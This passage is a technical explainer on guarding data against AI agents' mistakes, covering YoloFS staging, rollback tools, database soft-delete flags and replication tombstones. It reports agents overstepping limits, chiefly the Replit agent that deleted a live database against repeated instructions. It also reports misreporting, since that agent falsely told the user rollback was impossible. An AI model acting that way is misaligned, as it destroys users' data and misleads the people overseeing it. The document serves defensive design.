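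Under Keep Safe, the interval starts when a version is replaced or deleted, so if an agent overwrote a year-old document today, the user would still have a week to recover the old version.

Elephant accepted commands from whoever was logged in, so an agent with the user's permissions could presumably switch a folder to Keep One and then delete its files permanently. In *Self-Securing Storage*, Strunk, Goodson and colleagues assumed that an intruder might control the entire operating system, and built a storage server called S4 that keeps every version of every file for a guaranteed period, such as a week or a month, regardless of the commands it receives. Changing that period or erasing history requires separate administrative access, for example through a physical switch on the device. S4 also saves a version at every modification. Elephant saved one when a program closed the file, so an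 untrusted program could make many changes and have only the last one recorded.

S4 can run out of space for its history if an intruder, or an agent stuck in a loop, writes too much data. Strunk and colleagues considered three simple responses and found all of them flawed. Deleting the oldest versions would let an intruder destroy the data they were targeting, no longer saving versions would make later changes untraceable, and refusing new writes would block every user. S4 therefore slows down the machine that seems responsible, which gives a person time to step in. The protection reduced performance by less than 13%, and the researchers estimated that drives of 30 to 100 GB could hold several weeks of history.

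S4 would stop an agent from destroying its own history. It would help less with working out afterwards what the agent changed during a long session, because an agent usually works under the user's account and its changes would be mixed with the user's.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, sits on top of the computer's existing file system and serves as the root directory for every command the agent runs. The agent can therefore read and change files anywhere on the machine that the user's access rules allow, but YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files.

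YoloFS uses three structures to track an agent's changes. The flat file store is a directory that holds the content of every file the agent creates or changes, each under a number instead of a name. The override tree is an in-memory map of the paths the agent has changed. It links each path to a numbered file in the store, to a location on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted the file. The session journal is a running list of the changes to this map.

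When the agent opens a file, YoloFS checks the override tree first and falls back to the real disk if the path isn't there. The first time the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store and sends the edits to the copy.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a folder `a` that contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`. An agent makes six calls:

| Call | What the agent sees afterwards | What YoloFS does |
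|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | `x` is empty | Creates staged file 1 and links `a/x` to it |
| 2. Write new text to `a/x` | `x` has the new text | Writes to staged file 1 and adds nothing to the journal |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a` contains `x` and `z` | Marks `a/y` as absent |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a` contains `y`, with the new text, and `z` | Links `a/y` to staged file 1 and marks `a/x` as absent |
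| 5. Create a folder `c` | There is a new, empty folder `c` | Creates staged folder 2 and links `c` to it |
| 6. Move `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` contains `y` and `z`, and `a` is gone | Links `c/b` to the real folder `a` and marks `a` as absent |

The real disk still has `a` with the original `x`, `y` and `z`. When the user reviews the session, YoloFS replays the journal and lists the net changes: `a` has become `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. If the user rejects these changes, YoloFS clears the override tree, the store and the journal. The sixth call is quick even for a huge folder, because YoloFS changes one link without copying anything.

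YoloFS also uses the journal for snapshots. By default, it adds a marker to the journal after each command. If the agent changes a file before a marker and writes to it again afterward, YoloFS puts the new content in a new numbered file, so the earlier version survives. To return to a marker, which Zhong and colleagues call "travel", YoloFS rebuilds the override tree from the journal entries that led up to it. The abandoned entries stay in the journal, so the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what the agent tried.

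After every command, the agent receives a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The list is meant to help agents notice damage they have done, because they were found to often miss it and carry on.

The agent can move between snapshots, but only the user can commit or discard the session. The operating system's kernel identifies the agent's processes by their root directory and blocks them from committing the session or changing the access rules.

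Committing carries out the agent's deletions on the real disk. YoloFS would therefore save the invoice in the downloads folder only if the user noticed during the review that it was missing. A versioned file system underneath, with something like Elephant's second-chance interval, would also protect against losses that the user discovers later.

### What the tests found

Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS on the same 11 small projects, in each of which a routine command also destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it undid the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In one project, a code formatter rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent saw this in the list of changes, investigated, went back to the earlier snapshot and only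 then read the script. In another, a compiled program that was supposed to check the code deleted two files, and the agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool.

In the other three, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but treated it as normal. An installer replaced two settings files with production defaults, and a repair tool reset the settings it was meant to fix. The real files were safe in all three cases because nobody had committed the changes. But no human reviewers took part, so it isn't known how many users would have caught the problem.

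Hiding the destructive code made little difference: the agent accepted the damage in one of three projects with a readable script and one of three with a compiled program. It mattered more whether the damage seemed to fit the task. This is a problem for jobs like tidying a folder, where deletions are expected and a line reporting that "invoice (1).pdf" is gone would look like success.

The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the list of changes was short. In a build that writes thousands of files, one deleted document would be much easier to miss. But the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind current models, and a newer model may be better at spotting suspicious changes.

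The researchers also ran their 112 single-operation tasks with YoloFS. Claude Code completed 99% of them, compared with 98% without YoloFS, and interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Inside the project, YoloFS never interrupted the user, because it can hold back any change there until the end. Codex averaged the same number of interruptions but needed more tool calls, since it often had to run a command twice.

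Zhong and colleagues counted only the points at which the agent couldn't continue without the user, so their figure of 0.4 excludes the final review. This is a fair measure of autonomy, but the review also takes time, and a user who commits without reading the list is in much the same position as one who approves every prompt.

YoloFS barely slowed ordinary reading and writing. On a 1 GB file, its speed was within 2% of Ext4's, a standard Linux file system. That file was already in the store, so the result leaves out the copy that YoloFS makes when an agent first opens a large existing file for writing. In a longer test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched Ext4 except that committing more than 100,000 files at the end took an extra 3.5 seconds.

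### Why Git and ordinary snapshots fall short

Git tracks only files inside a repository and skips those the user has told it to ignore, which often include secrets and large datasets. Extending Git to every file an agent can reach would require repeatedly scanning the disk for changes and storing a separate copy of each changed file.

Some harnesses use `git worktree` to give each agent its own copy of a project. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, this duplicates every file, even if the agent never changes it, and works poorly for binary files such as designs and model weights. The sandbox shares files between copies and duplicates a file only when an agent writes to it.

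Anthropic tells users that Claude Code's checkpoints aren't a substitute for Git. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a snapshot. Rewinding to a checkpoint also skips symbolic and hard links, which give a second path to the same file. Some package managers use these links to install software in a project.

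The file systems ZFS and Btrfs have built-in snapshots, but these don't separate an agent's changes from anyone else's. According to the OpenZFS manual page *zfs-rollback.8*, a rollback discards all data that has changed since the snapshot. If the user wrote a report on the same file system while the agent was working, rolling back the agent's mistake would delete the report too. The user can go back past the latest snapshot only by letting the command destroy the newer ones. Users can avoid a rollback by copying individual files out of a snapshot, but they first have to work out which files the agent damaged. ZFS and Btrfs also each need a disk in their own format, so many users would have to move their existing data.

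OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, is closer to YoloFS. It puts a writable layer on top of a read-only one, so all changes go to the top layer and the original files remain intact. However, renaming an original file makes OverlayFS copy the whole file into the top layer. That layer also mixes the changes from all commands. To undo commands separately, a harness would have to add a new layer after each command, and every extra layer slows file lookups. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots.

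*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, a research file system that gives an agent several isolated branches in which to try different approaches. Once one branch commits, BranchFS invalidates the others. It can create a branch in under 350 microseconds and needs no administrator rights, partly because it runs outside the kernel. Running outside the kernel also slows ordinary file operations. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, operations such as renaming and deleting took more than 20 times as long on BranchFS as on the other file systems, and a bug stopped BranchFS after the first build of the Linux kernel. The testers developed a competing system, but the slowdown is plausible because BranchFS sends every operation through a separate program.

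YoloFS works with an existing disk without reformatting it. But it runs only on Linux, so it wouldn't have saved Tassos M's Windows drive or the Davidov family's photos on a Mac.

### Giving agents a rollback tool

The eight recoveries in the YoloFS test happened because the agent chose to return to an earlier state. Several research groups have studied this choice in 2026, mainly to help agents complete long tasks rather than to protect users' files.

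Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, added a rewind action to the agent's tools. At every step, the harness saves the workspace and the agent's context (the text the model works from). An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier step and return to it with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues put together themselves, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where the rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

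One of their tasks shows how rewind helps when an agent damages files. The agent had to repair an astronomy software library and preserve six deliberately broken image files that the library's tests needed. Both with and without rewind, the agent used a wrong setting that overwrote all six with valid images. Without rewind, it later created new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. With rewind, it returned to the step just before the damage, kept its repairs and completed the task. A third version restarted from the beginning after each failure. Each restart restored the original files but erased the agent's repairs to the library, and it never finished in 26 restarts.

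Restoring the files and the context together is important. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the context, success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% without any rewind, presumably because the agent's description of the files no longer matched the disk. Claude Code's rewind menu offers this context-only restore as "Restore conversation". Leaving out the note about the failed attempt also reduced success, to 51.2%.

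Each time these agents submitted their work, the test environment reported the first requirement they had failed. Most agents don't get this feedback, and one that wipes a folder without getting an error message has no such prompt to rewind. Even with the feedback, rewinding rescued only 30% of 50 stuck runs, compared with 8% when the agent kept trying without rewinding.

A rollback tool can also make an agent perform worse. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi et al., 2026) tested such a tool in four simulated environments: Minesweeper, a box-pushing puzzle, household chores and science experiments. When an untrained agent with a basic prompt received the tool, its success rate fell slightly in all four, for example from 8.0% to 7.2% in the science experiments. Training the model to use the tool reversed the effect. In Minesweeper, the trained agent won 58.8% of games without the tool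 and 63.5% with it. It reached 95.3% when it could make up to three attempts and carry over lessons from each, while the best competing method reached 70.8% under the same rules.

Another approach is to take the rollback decision away from the agent. In the system described in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can only request a rollback and give a reason. A reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, decides whether to grant it, and a further step picks the point to return to. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress at intervals, in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem. This may also be good for safety, since restoring an old state can wipe out later work.

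Yu and colleagues tested rollback and written reflection on mistakes, separately and together. In the science simulation, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with reflection alone, and 76.8% with both. An older rollback method did worse than no recovery, at 53.5%, although it rolled back about three times as often. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, a stronger model did slightly better with an existing reflection method (52.6%) than with the combined method (50.7%). Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the 24-step limit, which left little time to try again after a rollback.

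Rollback tools therefore seem worth giving to agents, but only in addition to staging. They save the user work when the agent catches its own mistake, but the user still needs the old files when the agent misses one.

### Secrets and effects outside the file system

No file system can undo a read, so YoloFS can pause one and ask the user first. By default, it asks before a command accesses the home directory. Suppose the agent builds a project with a malicious component that tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The prompt names the key file, so the user can judge the request much more easily than if the prompt showed only a harmless-looking build command. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

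YoloFS lets the user permanently allow or block a path, and the rule then applies to every command. But it doesn't prompt the user about access to files inside the project unless the user sets a rule for them, and many projects contain a file of passwords.

Restoring files doesn't reset programs that are still running. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a sandbox that saves both files and running programs, explains that after a rollback, a program can still hold the content of files that no longer exist on the disk. A text editor or database left running could then write that content back.

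None of these systems can undo effects on other machines. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), which tested snapshot-based rollback with a performance overhead of 14.5%, gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring the local files leaves the server running, and someone has to send the provider a separate request to shut it down. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that stages local changes much as YoloFS does. The system either blocks actions it can't stage or records that the agent has gone beyond what a rollback can restore.

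*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a mechanism for reversing effects on the outside world, such as a payment.

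## Deleted flags in databases

A staging file system like YoloFS protects files on one computer. Companies usually keep records such as customer details and invoices in a database, often on another machine, and an agent can change them with SQL, the standard database language. A common form of soft delete in databases is a column that marks a row as deleted.

### The pattern on two tables

Take a small company with one table for customers and one for invoices:

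```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
  id         integer PRIMARY KEY,
  email      text UNIQUE,
  deleted_at timestamp
);
CREATE TABLE invoices (
  id          integer PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id integer REFERENCES customers (id),
  amount      numeric,
  deleted_at  timestamp
);
```

`UNIQUE` stops two customers from having the same email address. `REFERENCES` makes `customer_id` a foreign key, so the database rejects an invoice for a customer who doesn't exist and won't delete a customer who still has invoices. Ana is customer 1, with invoices 101 (€400) and 102 (€250). Ben is customer 2, with invoice 103 (€90).

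To delete Ana, the application fills in her `deleted_at` column instead of sending a `DELETE` command. Every query for current customers then has to filter out the marked rows, and a restore takes one line:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 1;  -- delete
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;      -- list
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = NULL WHERE id = 1;   -- restore
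```

### How the pattern fails

The simplest failure is forgetting to filter out deleted rows. Suppose someone soft-deletes invoice 102 because it was a duplicate. `SELECT sum(amount) FROM invoices` still returns €740, although the live invoices add up to €490. Software libraries can add the filter automatically, but Hall points out in *The hard truth about soft deletion* that they don't cover hand-written SQL or other programs that use the same database.

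Ruby Weekly's *The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos* describes how an engineer at a ticketing company removed such a library from one table, which held temporary claims on concert seats. Without the automatic filter, a background job picked up claims already marked as deleted and put paid-for seats back on sale. The company had to refund hundreds of double bookings.

Foreign keys also stop protecting the data. The database would reject a real `DELETE` of Ana because her invoices refer to her. It accepts the `UPDATE` because her row is still there. Invoice 101 then stays live under a deleted customer. A list of unpaid invoices that shows only live customers omits that invoice, so nobody asks Ana for the €400. Brandur Leach, a programmer and critic of soft deletion, gives much the same example in a passage that *Auditing deletes with Ecto* (2025) quotes. Hall also warns that a library that soft-deletes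 a customer can permanently delete the customer's invoices if nobody has set them up for soft deletion.

If Ana signs up again after her account is deleted, the database rejects her email address because addresses must be unique and the deleted row still has hers. The usual fix is to enforce uniqueness only among live rows, which databases such as PostgreSQL support. Ana can then open a new account, but restoring the old one fails because two live rows would have the same address.

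Restoring a customer with all their data takes more than the one-line command. Suppose the application marks Ana and invoice 101, her only live invoice, as deleted. The one-line command restores Ana without any invoices. Unmarking all her invoices would also restore 102, a duplicate that someone had deleted on purpose. The application could restore only the invoices with the same deletion time as Ana, if it recorded the times consistently. In *Soft-deletes are bad, m'kay?*, Frans Bouma describes the task as recovering a graph, meaning a set of linked rows, and doubts that the average system will ever have the code to do it.

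Restoring a deleted record may take more than a database change. *The challenges of soft delete*, by Alex B, notes that creating a record can involve calls to outside systems, and describes restoration code that was always a buggy, partial copy of the creation code. The team eventually removed it and made every restore go through the normal creation process, which also checked old data against current rules. However, if that process assigns a new identifier, links to the old one break. This problem slowed Atlassian's recovery from a mass deletion in 2022.

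Finally, dead rows build up. Alex B has seen Terraform, a tool that sets up infrastructure from configuration files, delete and recreate records on every run, eventually leaving millions of dead rows. An agent that keeps retrying a task could do the same. Purging the rows also takes care, because the database won't remove Ana's row until both of her invoices are gone.

### The dispute over whether to use a flag

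Leach's main argument against soft deletion is that people hardly ever restore deleted data. In an essay quoted by Changelog's *Soft deletion probably isn't worth it*, he recalls that Heroku, Stripe and his employer at the time all used soft deletion. As far as he knew, nobody at any of them had used it to restore anything in more than ten years.

Brandur Leach prefers to actually delete the row and keep a copy in a separate table. His follow-up post gives code that does this with a trigger, a procedure the database runs automatically when a certain event occurs. When a row is deleted from the invoices table, the trigger copies its full content to a table called `deleted_record`, along with the original table's name, the row's identifier and the time. Queries on live tables don't have to filter out deleted rows, and foreign keys work normally. After months of use, Leach had found no problems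 and estimated that the change had prevented dozens of bugs.

A table like this mainly preserves information. Leach doesn't expect to undelete from it, and thinks undeleting probably wouldn't have worked with `deleted_at` either. Willison, in *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, adds that a separate table makes it easy to expire old records. Alex B's version also records which deletion caused each of the others. If deleting Ana's account also deletes her invoices, the copy of each invoice records that deletion as the cause, so someone restoring the account can find exactly the rows deleted with it.

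Oren Eini, who develops the database RavenDB, objects to deletion itself. In *Avoid Soft Deletes*, he describes a customer record that still points to a soft-deleted order as the customer's latest, and calls the result effectively corrupt data. In a later post, *Modeling discussions*, he argues that a company cancels an invoice, which has tax consequences, and refunds a payment, so the software should block the deletion and offer the right business action. He also warns that a deleted flag can conflict with a customer's legal right to erasure.

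People who defend deleted flags mostly work on systems where users want deleted data back or where records have to be kept for a while. One commenter on Bouma's post runs an online system for traffic collision reports, each of which can span more than 30 tables. A customer who deletes three days of work wants it back immediately, and clearing a flag is faster than fetching rows from an archive. Another commenter runs a discussion forum and uses the flag to hide posts from users but not moderators. In a Hacker News discussion started by evanmoran, a commenter writes that financial firms mark records as closed or expired and purge them later, and that a loan can stay in the live system for well over a year after closing.

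These are all personal reports about different kinds of software. Leach may not have heard about every restore by a support team, and a safeguard can be worth having even if people rarely need it. Alex B agrees that 99% of archived records will never be read again, but says recoveries do happen. Most of the critics also want to keep the deleted data, but somewhere else, so the dispute is more about whether deleted rows should share a table with live ones than about recoverable deletion itself.

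For agents, the critics' design is probably better. Leach's ten years without an undelete are evidence about mistakes made by people, and agents can delete far more before anyone checks. Recovery is therefore more valuable with agents, but the flag is still not a good way to provide it, because an agent that writes its own queries is also likely to leave out the filter.

### When an agent writes the SQL

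A flag protects data only if the program sets it. A customer-service agent that can only call the application's own delete function gets soft deletion automatically. A coding agent with a database connection can write `DELETE FROM invoices` itself, which removes the rows outright, just as `rm` deletes files without moving them to the trash folder.

The flag is also easy to damage. If an agent tries to restore Ana and leaves out `WHERE id = 1`, the command restores every deleted customer and erases the record of which ones were deleted.

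One remedy is to make the database turn each `DELETE` into an `UPDATE`. Evil Martians' *Soft deletion with PostgreSQL* does this with rules, which rewrite a command before PostgreSQL runs it. In its example, a rule on the orders table worked for single orders, but deleting a user then failed because the rule kept PostgreSQL from removing that user's orders too. A second rule made the user's deletion soft but left the orders live, so the post adds a third to mark them as deleted. It also hides deleted rows from programs by replacing each table with a view, a saved query that behaves like a table.

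Dashbit's *Soft deletes with Ecto and PostgreSQL* adapts the method and says it protects against accidental deletion even when someone types commands directly into the database. But both versions can be turned off. Anyone connected to the database can run `SET rules.soft_deletion TO off` in the Evil Martians version, and the table's owner can disable the rule in Dashbit's.

Rewriting a delete as an update can also mislead an agent. PostgreSQL reports `DELETE 0`, meaning it deleted no rows, even though the flag has changed. An agent may take this as a failure and try a stronger command. Eini's RavenDB deliberately doesn't support this conversion, because he thinks it confuses people about what the system is doing. It can reject the delete with an error instead, which at least gives an agent a clear answer.

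The database can also restrict the agent's permissions. The following command lets an agent read the customers table and mark rows as deleted, but do nothing else to it:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (deleted_at) ON customers TO agent;
```

In PostgreSQL, an agent's account needs separate permission for `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table, and normally must own a table to remove it with `DROP TABLE`. An agent that writes invoices needs broader permission to update them, and could still set every amount to zero. The old amounts can be recovered from a history table if a trigger saves the previous version of a row on every update and deletion. The trigger can run with its owner's permissions, so the agent needs no access to the history table.

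Triggers also miss some deletions. PostgreSQL doesn't run delete triggers for `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`, although it allows a separate trigger that blocks or handles `TRUNCATE`. The broadest protection inside the database service is point-in-time recovery, which rebuilds the database as it was at a chosen moment.

| What the agent does | Flag set by the application | Trigger that copies deleted rows | Trigger that also copies old versions | Point-in-time recovery |
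|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the application's delete function | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Sends `DELETE` | Lost | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Overwrites values with `UPDATE` | Lost | Lost | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Sends `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE` | Lost | Lost | Lost | Recoverable |
| Deletes the whole database service | Lost | Lost | Lost | Depends on where the history is |

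Coding agents often need the more dangerous permissions, because changing an application can mean changing its tables.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the application's live database, even though Lemkin had told it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

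80 Level quotes the agent as saying that it saw the database appeared empty, "panicked" and ran `npm run db:push` without permission. The agent said it had thought this was safe because Drizzle, the tool behind the command, reported no changes. Drizzle's push command alters a database's tables to match their description in the code, so a safeguard that watched only for `DELETE` might have missed it. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. If the database did look empty before the command ran, something else may have removed the data.

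The agent then misinformed Lemkin about recovery. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (The Register, 2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he wrote that Replit had assured him a database rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit had introduced this feature before the incident. Soto (2025) explained in *Replit App History*, a May post for the database company Neon, that each checkpoint covered the application's data as well as its code, and that the history typically went back up to seven days. The Stack also found a statement in Replit's guide that a rollback included database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. The agent may have made up its answer, which nearly stopped Lemkin from recovering the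 data. If he had believed it for a week, the history might have expired. SaaStr concludes that companies should verify their recovery procedures without relying on an AI system.

The underlying problem was that the application's preview and live versions shared a database, which Lemkin says he hadn't realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", according to SFist (2025), and announced separate databases for development and live use. The agent would work only on the development database by default. SaaStr says Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation and added a mode for planning without making changes.

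### Going back to an earlier moment

Many databases write each change to a log before applying it to the main data. Point-in-time recovery combines a saved copy of the database with this log to rebuild the data as it stood just before a mistake. This works for a `DELETE`, a bad `UPDATE` or a dropped table, because the log includes every change.

According to Replit's current recovery guide, a checkpoint rollback restores the development database and does not affect the live one. The live database has its own point-in-time recovery, which is on by default and lets people with edit access restore the data to any second in the past seven days. They can also shorten that period to six hours or turn recovery off.

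Like a ZFS rollback, a restore discards correct changes made since the chosen moment, such as new invoices. Replit's users can later go back to an earlier point but can't go forward again, so those invoices would be lost. A safer method is to open a copy of the database from before the damage and use it to restore only the damaged rows.

Replit offers a read-only view of earlier data that helps with this, but it may not show data from before a change of database credentials. Changing the credentials is a sensible response to an out-of-control agent, but it would be better to look at the earlier data first.

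The restore can also fail. In the forum post *Lost of database records*, a Replit user describes losing every record in a database on a Sunday and getting only an error from the restore function. By Friday, support still hadn't restored the data and the seven-day history was about to run out. Replit also offers daily backups that don't depend on this history.

Recovery features inside a database service may be lost when the service itself is deleted. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code erased the live infrastructure of engineer Alexey Grigorev's website, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop, and a setup mistake there left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates it was supposed to clean up. He recovered the data with help from Amazon Web Services support staff. A trigger or a ban on `DELETE` wouldn't have helped,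 because the agent removed the database without using SQL.

### Letting the agent work on a branch

The agent can also work on a branch, a separate version of the database that starts with the same data. Like YoloFS, a branch keeps the agent's changes apart from the real data and copies only what the agent changes. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, argues that agents need this kind of guarantee from the systems they work in, because better models and prompts can't rule out a catastrophic mistake.

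Database transactions group several changes so that the database keeps either all of them or none, but they are designed for short pieces of work. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains that a long transaction stops the database from clearing out old versions of rows, and that transactions don't provide named versions that an agent can leave and return to. In its example, an agent adds a loyalty tier to each customer. The agent creates one branch for the new column and a second, based on the first, to fill in its values. If nearly every customer ends up in the lowest tier, the agent can go back to the first branch and try different thresholds.

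Ang and colleagues tested four database products with branching and two methods built into PostgreSQL on five kinds of simulated agent work. None completed all five within the two-hour limit. Dolt, which stores data in a structure modelled on Git, completed three: software development, tracing the cause of a failure and data cleaning. Neon completed only the failure tracing. It finished 25 of 100 steps in software development and 26 of 200 in data cleaning, mainly because its cloud service allowed at most 20 live branches at a time.

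Creating a branch took about 25 times as long on Neon as on Dolt, and switching to one took about 1,500 times as long. Some of this difference comes from the test setup, since Neon ran as a cloud service and Dolt ran on the researchers' own server. However, Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's queries stay fast because it gives each branch its own computing resources.

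*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) concludes from these tests that current branching databases don't support agent workloads. This conclusion applies to agents that explore hundreds or thousands of alternatives, which the benchmark mostly measures. Protecting a company's invoices from one agent may take only a single branch, well below Neon's limit.

The harder problem with a single branch is putting the agent's work back into the real database. Customers keep placing orders while the agent works, and replacing the original with the agent's branch would discard those orders. Someone has to compare the two versions and merge them, and according to Ang and colleagues, only Dolt fully supports both steps. The benchmark doesn't test this situation because it assumes nobody else is using the database.

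## Tombstones in replicated data

Merging an agent's branch into the real database requires comparing two copies of the same data. If an invoice is in one copy and missing from the other, the copies alone don't show whether someone added it to the first or deleted it from the second.

Systems that always keep several copies of their data have to answer this question each time they compare the copies. Without a tombstone, they would restore the deleted item from another machine, so the tombstone has to spread to every copy, just as a new item would.

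### From deleted flags to death certificates

Johnson and Thomas (1975), in *The Maintenance of Duplicate Databases*, designed a user database for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with a copy at each site that handled logins. They called deletion "the main problem" for such a system.

In their example, sites A, B and C all hold the same entry. Someone deletes it at A, and someone else changes it at B before the deletion reaches B. If the deletion reaches C first, C removes the entry, then creates it again when B's change arrives.

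Johnson and Thomas proposed keeping the entry and flagging it as deleted. They also gave every entry a creation time, separate from the time of its last change. When B's change reaches C, the creation time shows that the change belongs to the old entry, so C ignores it. If someone has recreated the entry since the deletion, the new version has a later creation time, so C accepts it.

A site could remove a flagged entry for good only after every other site had confirmed the deletion. This is safe, but one broken machine can delay the clean-up everywhere. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989, expanded from a 1987 conference paper) reports that in a Xerox directory service with several hundred servers, some server was fairly likely to be down for hours or even days at any given time.

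"Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance" (1987) describes "death certificates", which replace deleted items, carry timestamps and spread like ordinary data. When a certificate meets an older copy of the item, the server removes that copy. The simplest way to limit the number of certificates is to discard each one after a fixed time, such as 30 days. But a server that returns on day 40 with an old copy can bring the item back. Keeping certificates longer reduces this risk but takes up more space.

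### Keeping a few certificates for years

Demers and colleagues found a way to extend the protection with less storage. All servers keep a new certificate for an initial period. Most then delete it, while a few, chosen at random, keep a dormant copy. If an old version of the item later reaches a server with a dormant copy, that server reactivates the certificate and spreads it again.

The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose users delete *d* items a day and there are *n* servers. If every server keeps every certificate for τ days, the network stores *n·d·τ* certificates at any time. With dormant copies, all *n* servers keep each certificate for τ₁ days, and *r* of them keep it for a further τ₂ days. For both schemes to use the same space, the totals must be equal, and *d* cancels out:

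```
n·τ = n·τ₁ + r·τ₂
τ₂ = (τ − τ₁) · n / r
```

Xerox stored some parts of its directory on as many as 300 servers. If every server keeps a deletion's certificate for 30 days, the certificate takes up 300 × 30 = 9,000 certificate-days of storage. If every server instead keeps it for 15 days and four of them keep it longer, the same amount of storage allows a dormant period of 15 × 300 / 4 = 1,125 days on those four. This extends the total protection from 30 days to more than three years.

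Because only *r* servers hold each certificate, the network can lose one more easily. Once half the servers have failed permanently, the chance that all *r* holders of a given certificate have failed is 2⁻ʳ, or one in 16 with four holders. Using ten holders reduces that chance to about one in 1,000 but shortens the dormant period to 450 days.

The initial period also has to be long enough for a certificate to reach every server, which takes longer as the network grows. If the period is too short, old copies keep reactivating dormant certificates. The extra traffic slows the spread of new certificates, which leaves more old copies in the network. Demers and colleagues warn that this eventually leads to "catastrophic failure".

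Demers and colleagues give each certificate two dates so that a server can reactivate it without cancelling newer data. The original date determines which copies the certificate cancels, and the activation date determines how long it keeps spreading. Suppose a user deletes an item on 1 March and creates it again on 10 March, and an old copy from February turns up on 1 June. If the certificate had only one date and the server changed it to 1 June, the certificate would also cancel the version from 10 March.

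### How deleted data returns in Cassandra

Cassandra uses a single time limit, the ten-day grace period. When it deletes a value, it writes a tombstone to a new file and leaves the old value in an existing one. A later clean-up called compaction merges these files. According to Apache Cassandra's documentation, compaction can remove a tombstone only after the grace period, and only if it also processes any files that might contain older data covered by that tombstone.

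Another process, repair, compares the machines' copies and fills in what is missing. Suppose machines A, B and C all store a customer's old address, and an agent deletes it while C is offline:

| Day | Event | A and B hold | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent deletes the address | A tombstone | The old address |
| 10 | The grace period ends | An expired tombstone | The old address |
| 11 | C comes back online | An expired tombstone | The old address |
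| 12 | Compaction runs on A and B | Nothing | The old address |
| 13 | Repair runs | The old address | The old address |

If C had returned on day 5 and an operator had run repair before day 10, repair would have copied the tombstone to C and the address would have stayed deleted.

IBM's support note *Data Resurrection in DSE and Cassandra* reproduces the situation of day 11 on three machines with a grace period of five seconds. A query returned the deleted row, though the result depended on which machines answered. At this stage an operator can still fix the problem by extending the grace period or by running repair, which also spreads expired tombstones. After compaction has removed the tombstones, as on day 13, running repair undoes the deletion, and the only remedy is to delete the data again.

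IBM advises operators to repair all machines regularly within the grace period. Cassandra also has an option that keeps each tombstone until repair has covered the data. Another approach is to set an expiry date when writing data, so that each copy has the date and doesn't need to receive a deletion later. An agent that shortened the grace period to free up disk space would make deleted data more likely to reappear, probably without seeing any error.

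### The opposite of a trash folder

A tombstone keeps old copies of data from undoing a deletion, but unlike a trash folder, it doesn't protect content that was deleted by mistake. If the agent in the example had mistakenly deleted the customer's current address, C would have held the last good copy, and a timely repair would have sent the tombstone to C and removed that copy too. Keeping data on three machines protects it against hardware failure but not against a wrong command, because the system is designed to carry out the command on all three.

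Tombstones can interfere with recovery. Cassandra ignores any value older than the tombstone, so a value restored with its original timestamp would stay hidden. Whoever restores it has to write it with a new timestamp.

A system for agents needs to keep deleted content where a person can restore it, and to use a tombstone to prevent it from being accidentally restored from other copies. How long to keep the content depends on how quickly people notice a loss, but the tombstone has to last longer than any old copy might stay disconnected.

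### Agents that put things back

Suppose two coding agents work on separate copies of a project. One removes an obsolete login module at the user's request. The other, which started earlier, finds that its code still refers to the module and writes the module again.

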